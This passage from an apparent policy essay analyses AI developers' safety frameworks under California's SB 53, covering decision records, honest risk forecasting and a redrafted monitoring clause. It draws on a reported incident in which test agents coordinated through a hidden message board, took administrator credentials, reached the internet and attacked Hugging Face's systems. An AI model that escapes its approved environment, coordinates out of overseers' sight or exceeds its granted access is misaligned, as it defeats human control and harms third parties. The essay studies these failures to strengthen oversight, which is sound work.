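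Separating the legal document from the voluntary policy lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. If every aspiration went into the legal document, the company's lawyers would soon remove most of them. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But the duty to follow a framework ensures this only for commitments in the legal document, and a developer can move a difficult one into the voluntary policy.

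The separation also doesn't protect a company from claims that it misled people. SB 53's ban on false statements and California's Unfair Competition Law can both apply to a voluntary policy. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of flouting its own policies, which include the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

A drafter who wants a legal document separate from the safety framework should state at the top of each which one binds the company, and list the points on which they differ. Cross-references can undo the separation. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, so a claimant could argue that the appendix has become part of the legal promise. Staff also need to know which document to follow in an emergency, so both should contain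 the same rule for emergencies.

### What a decision record should contain

A framework sets general rules, but after a failure reviewers will ask about particular decisions. A decision record is a dated note of one such decision, and a page is usually enough. A developer should write one for each release, exception, judgment about a threshold, and restart after a warning, but does not need one for every experiment.

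OpenAI's legal framework already requires part of this: the company must write down why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. The framework does not mention a probability, rejected alternatives or dissent. Anthropic partly addresses dissent by sending internal criticism of each risk report to the board and the trust together with the decision.

The table shows what a record of the July restart could have looked like. The dates, alerts and failed connection attempts are real, and everything else is invented.

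| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision, date and owner | 6 July, 16:00 UTC. The head of research security approves restarting the hacking tests on 7 July, with staff watching live. |
| Evidence | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Engineers have fixed the known flaws, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed today. Nobody has yet explained how the agents were sharing information. |
| Forecast | Chance that an agent reaches a machine outside the approved list within 14 days: 1 percent with live monitoring, 3 percent without. Four people's estimates with monitoring ranged from 0.5 to 6 percent. Likely damage: $100 million. |
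| Rejected alternatives and their cost | A two-week pause, $2 million. Cutting the tests off from the shared service, which would make a third of the tasks unusable. |
| Dissent | One engineer would wait until somebody has explained the message board. The owner's reply: live monitoring should catch any new board within an hour. |
| What would change the decision | Any connection from a test machine to an outside address, or any new exchange of messages between agents. |

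The decision passes the Hand formula on these figures, but the record also shows that the highest of the four estimates was 6 percent, which would have justified the pause. A reader would want to know why the owner preferred the lower figure.

The last entry might have been the most useful. Agents reached the internet six minutes after midnight on 8 July and built a new message board the same day. If staff had been watching for the two events in the record, they would have had a written reason to stop the tests three days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems.

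The owner should sign the record before acting and add later thoughts only as separate, dated notes. The record should include dissent, though this is uncomfortable because the dissenter may turn out to be right. The dissenter will probably testify anyway, and without a record the company cannot show that it considered the objection and had an answer. A file with no disagreement would also look staged.

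### Why the forecast matters, and why it has to be honest

Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. If OpenAI had a signed forecast, dated 6 July, that put the chance of an escape at 1 percent, it could show that informed people thought an escape unlikely before they knew the outcome. All its other evidence on that point would come from witnesses' memories of what they used to think, and hindsight bias affects those memories. A forecast is therefore the best available answer to a claim that the harm was obvious.

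A written forecast of the risk helps the developer in a later review only if the people who wrote it believed it. A manager who wants the tests to go ahead has a reason to put the chance of trouble at 1 percent whatever the evidence, and an engineer who fears blame has a reason to put it at 20. If messages from the same afternoon show that the team privately expected trouble, a low forecast becomes evidence of bad faith, and the developer would have been better off without one.

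Forecasters should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, and some of them should have nothing to gain if the developer goes ahead. They should define the event they are forecasting precisely enough that someone can later determine from the logs whether it happened; "a serious incident" is too vague.

The developer can also score its forecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For someone who truly believes the probability is q but writes p, the expected score is

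q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q, so honesty is the best strategy. The penalty for shading the number is (p − q)², though, and for rare events this is tiny. Writing 1 percent instead of 5 adds only 0.0016 to the expected score.

For rare events, comparing many forecasts with their outcomes is more informative than judging a single forecast. If a developer makes 100 independent forecasts of 1 percent, it should expect about one failure, so a single failure is no sign of dishonesty or carelessness. If the forecasts were right, the chance of six failures would be less than one in 1,000, and a claimant could fairly say that the developer's 1 percent forecasts were unreliable. Few developers will have 100 comparable forecasts at first, which is a reason to start recording them early and to include decisions that turned out well.

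### Rewriting one clause

The sentence "We monitor internal evaluations closely" in a draft framework would not require anyone to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI could have argued that it met this standard on 27 June, since its responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing.

A usable version might read:

> The on-call safety engineer must investigate any report, from a monitoring tool or a member of staff, that a model in training or testing has reached, or tried to reach, a machine, account or network outside the run's approved list. Every run using the same model or the affected service pauses automatically unless the engineer establishes within 30 minutes that this did not happen. This rule applies whatever the purpose of the test. Only the head of research security or a named deputy may restart the runs, after signing a decision record. The engineer enters every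 report in a single log, and the safety committee receives the entry within 24 hours of any pause.

The trigger is an event, so nobody has to decide first whether it is serious. The automatic pause also protects the developer when staff miss the time limit. If staff handle 480 alerts a year and answer 98 percent of them on time, they will be late about ten times. If the clause only required an answer within 30 minutes, each late answer could be a breach. With the automatic pause, a late answer only means that the runs stop. OpenAI is working on a similar system that ends tests when the people it alerts don't respond.

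The 30-minute rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes an exception for false positives. In a hacking test, a responder might call real scanning of the company's network a false positive because the test's purpose is hacking. The sentence about a test's purpose fills this gap in the rule.

The original sentence might not have applied to the warning of around 26 May, because the first messages between agents came from training runs and the sentence mentions only evaluations. Under the new clause, the team that saw forbidden internet access would have had to report it, and the runs sharing the affected service would have paused. The security staff would have known about the message board a month earlier, and the alert of 27 June would have been the second entry in the same log.

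An earlier pause might also have changed the model. OpenAI trained the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. Closing both in May might have given it less practice at using them, though nobody has shown that this would have changed its behavior in July.

The clause would clearly have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that agents were using the shared service to move through the network, so the on-call staff could not have let the run continue. Agents had obtained administrator credentials on 26 June and used that access until 4 July. A pause would have ended their access about a week earlier, and investigators would probably have found the compromise before the service failed.

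It is much less certain that the clause would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got out in July through a separate flaw that nobody knew about. If OpenAI had paused on 27 June, repaired the flaws it could find and restarted a few days later, agents might still have found the unknown one. Requiring a signed record before a restart could have mattered more than the pause, because the person signing would have had to learn about the message board.

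The clause also has no effect unless a person or a monitor notices the problem. As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI noticed between 8 and 13 July. The drafter therefore needs a second clause that prohibits running any model with access to tools unless its monitor is working. OpenAI has since adopted such a requirement for training and evaluating its more capable models, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to the company's technical report, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

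A clause written after studying an accident will fit that accident. Before adopting this clause, a developer should test it against a few months of its own alerts, including many that turned out to be harmless, and measure how often it would have stopped work and how much disruption the stops would have caused. The developer should also test it on incidents its author did not have in mind. For example, the clause would not be triggered by an agent that deletes a colleague's files on an approved machine.
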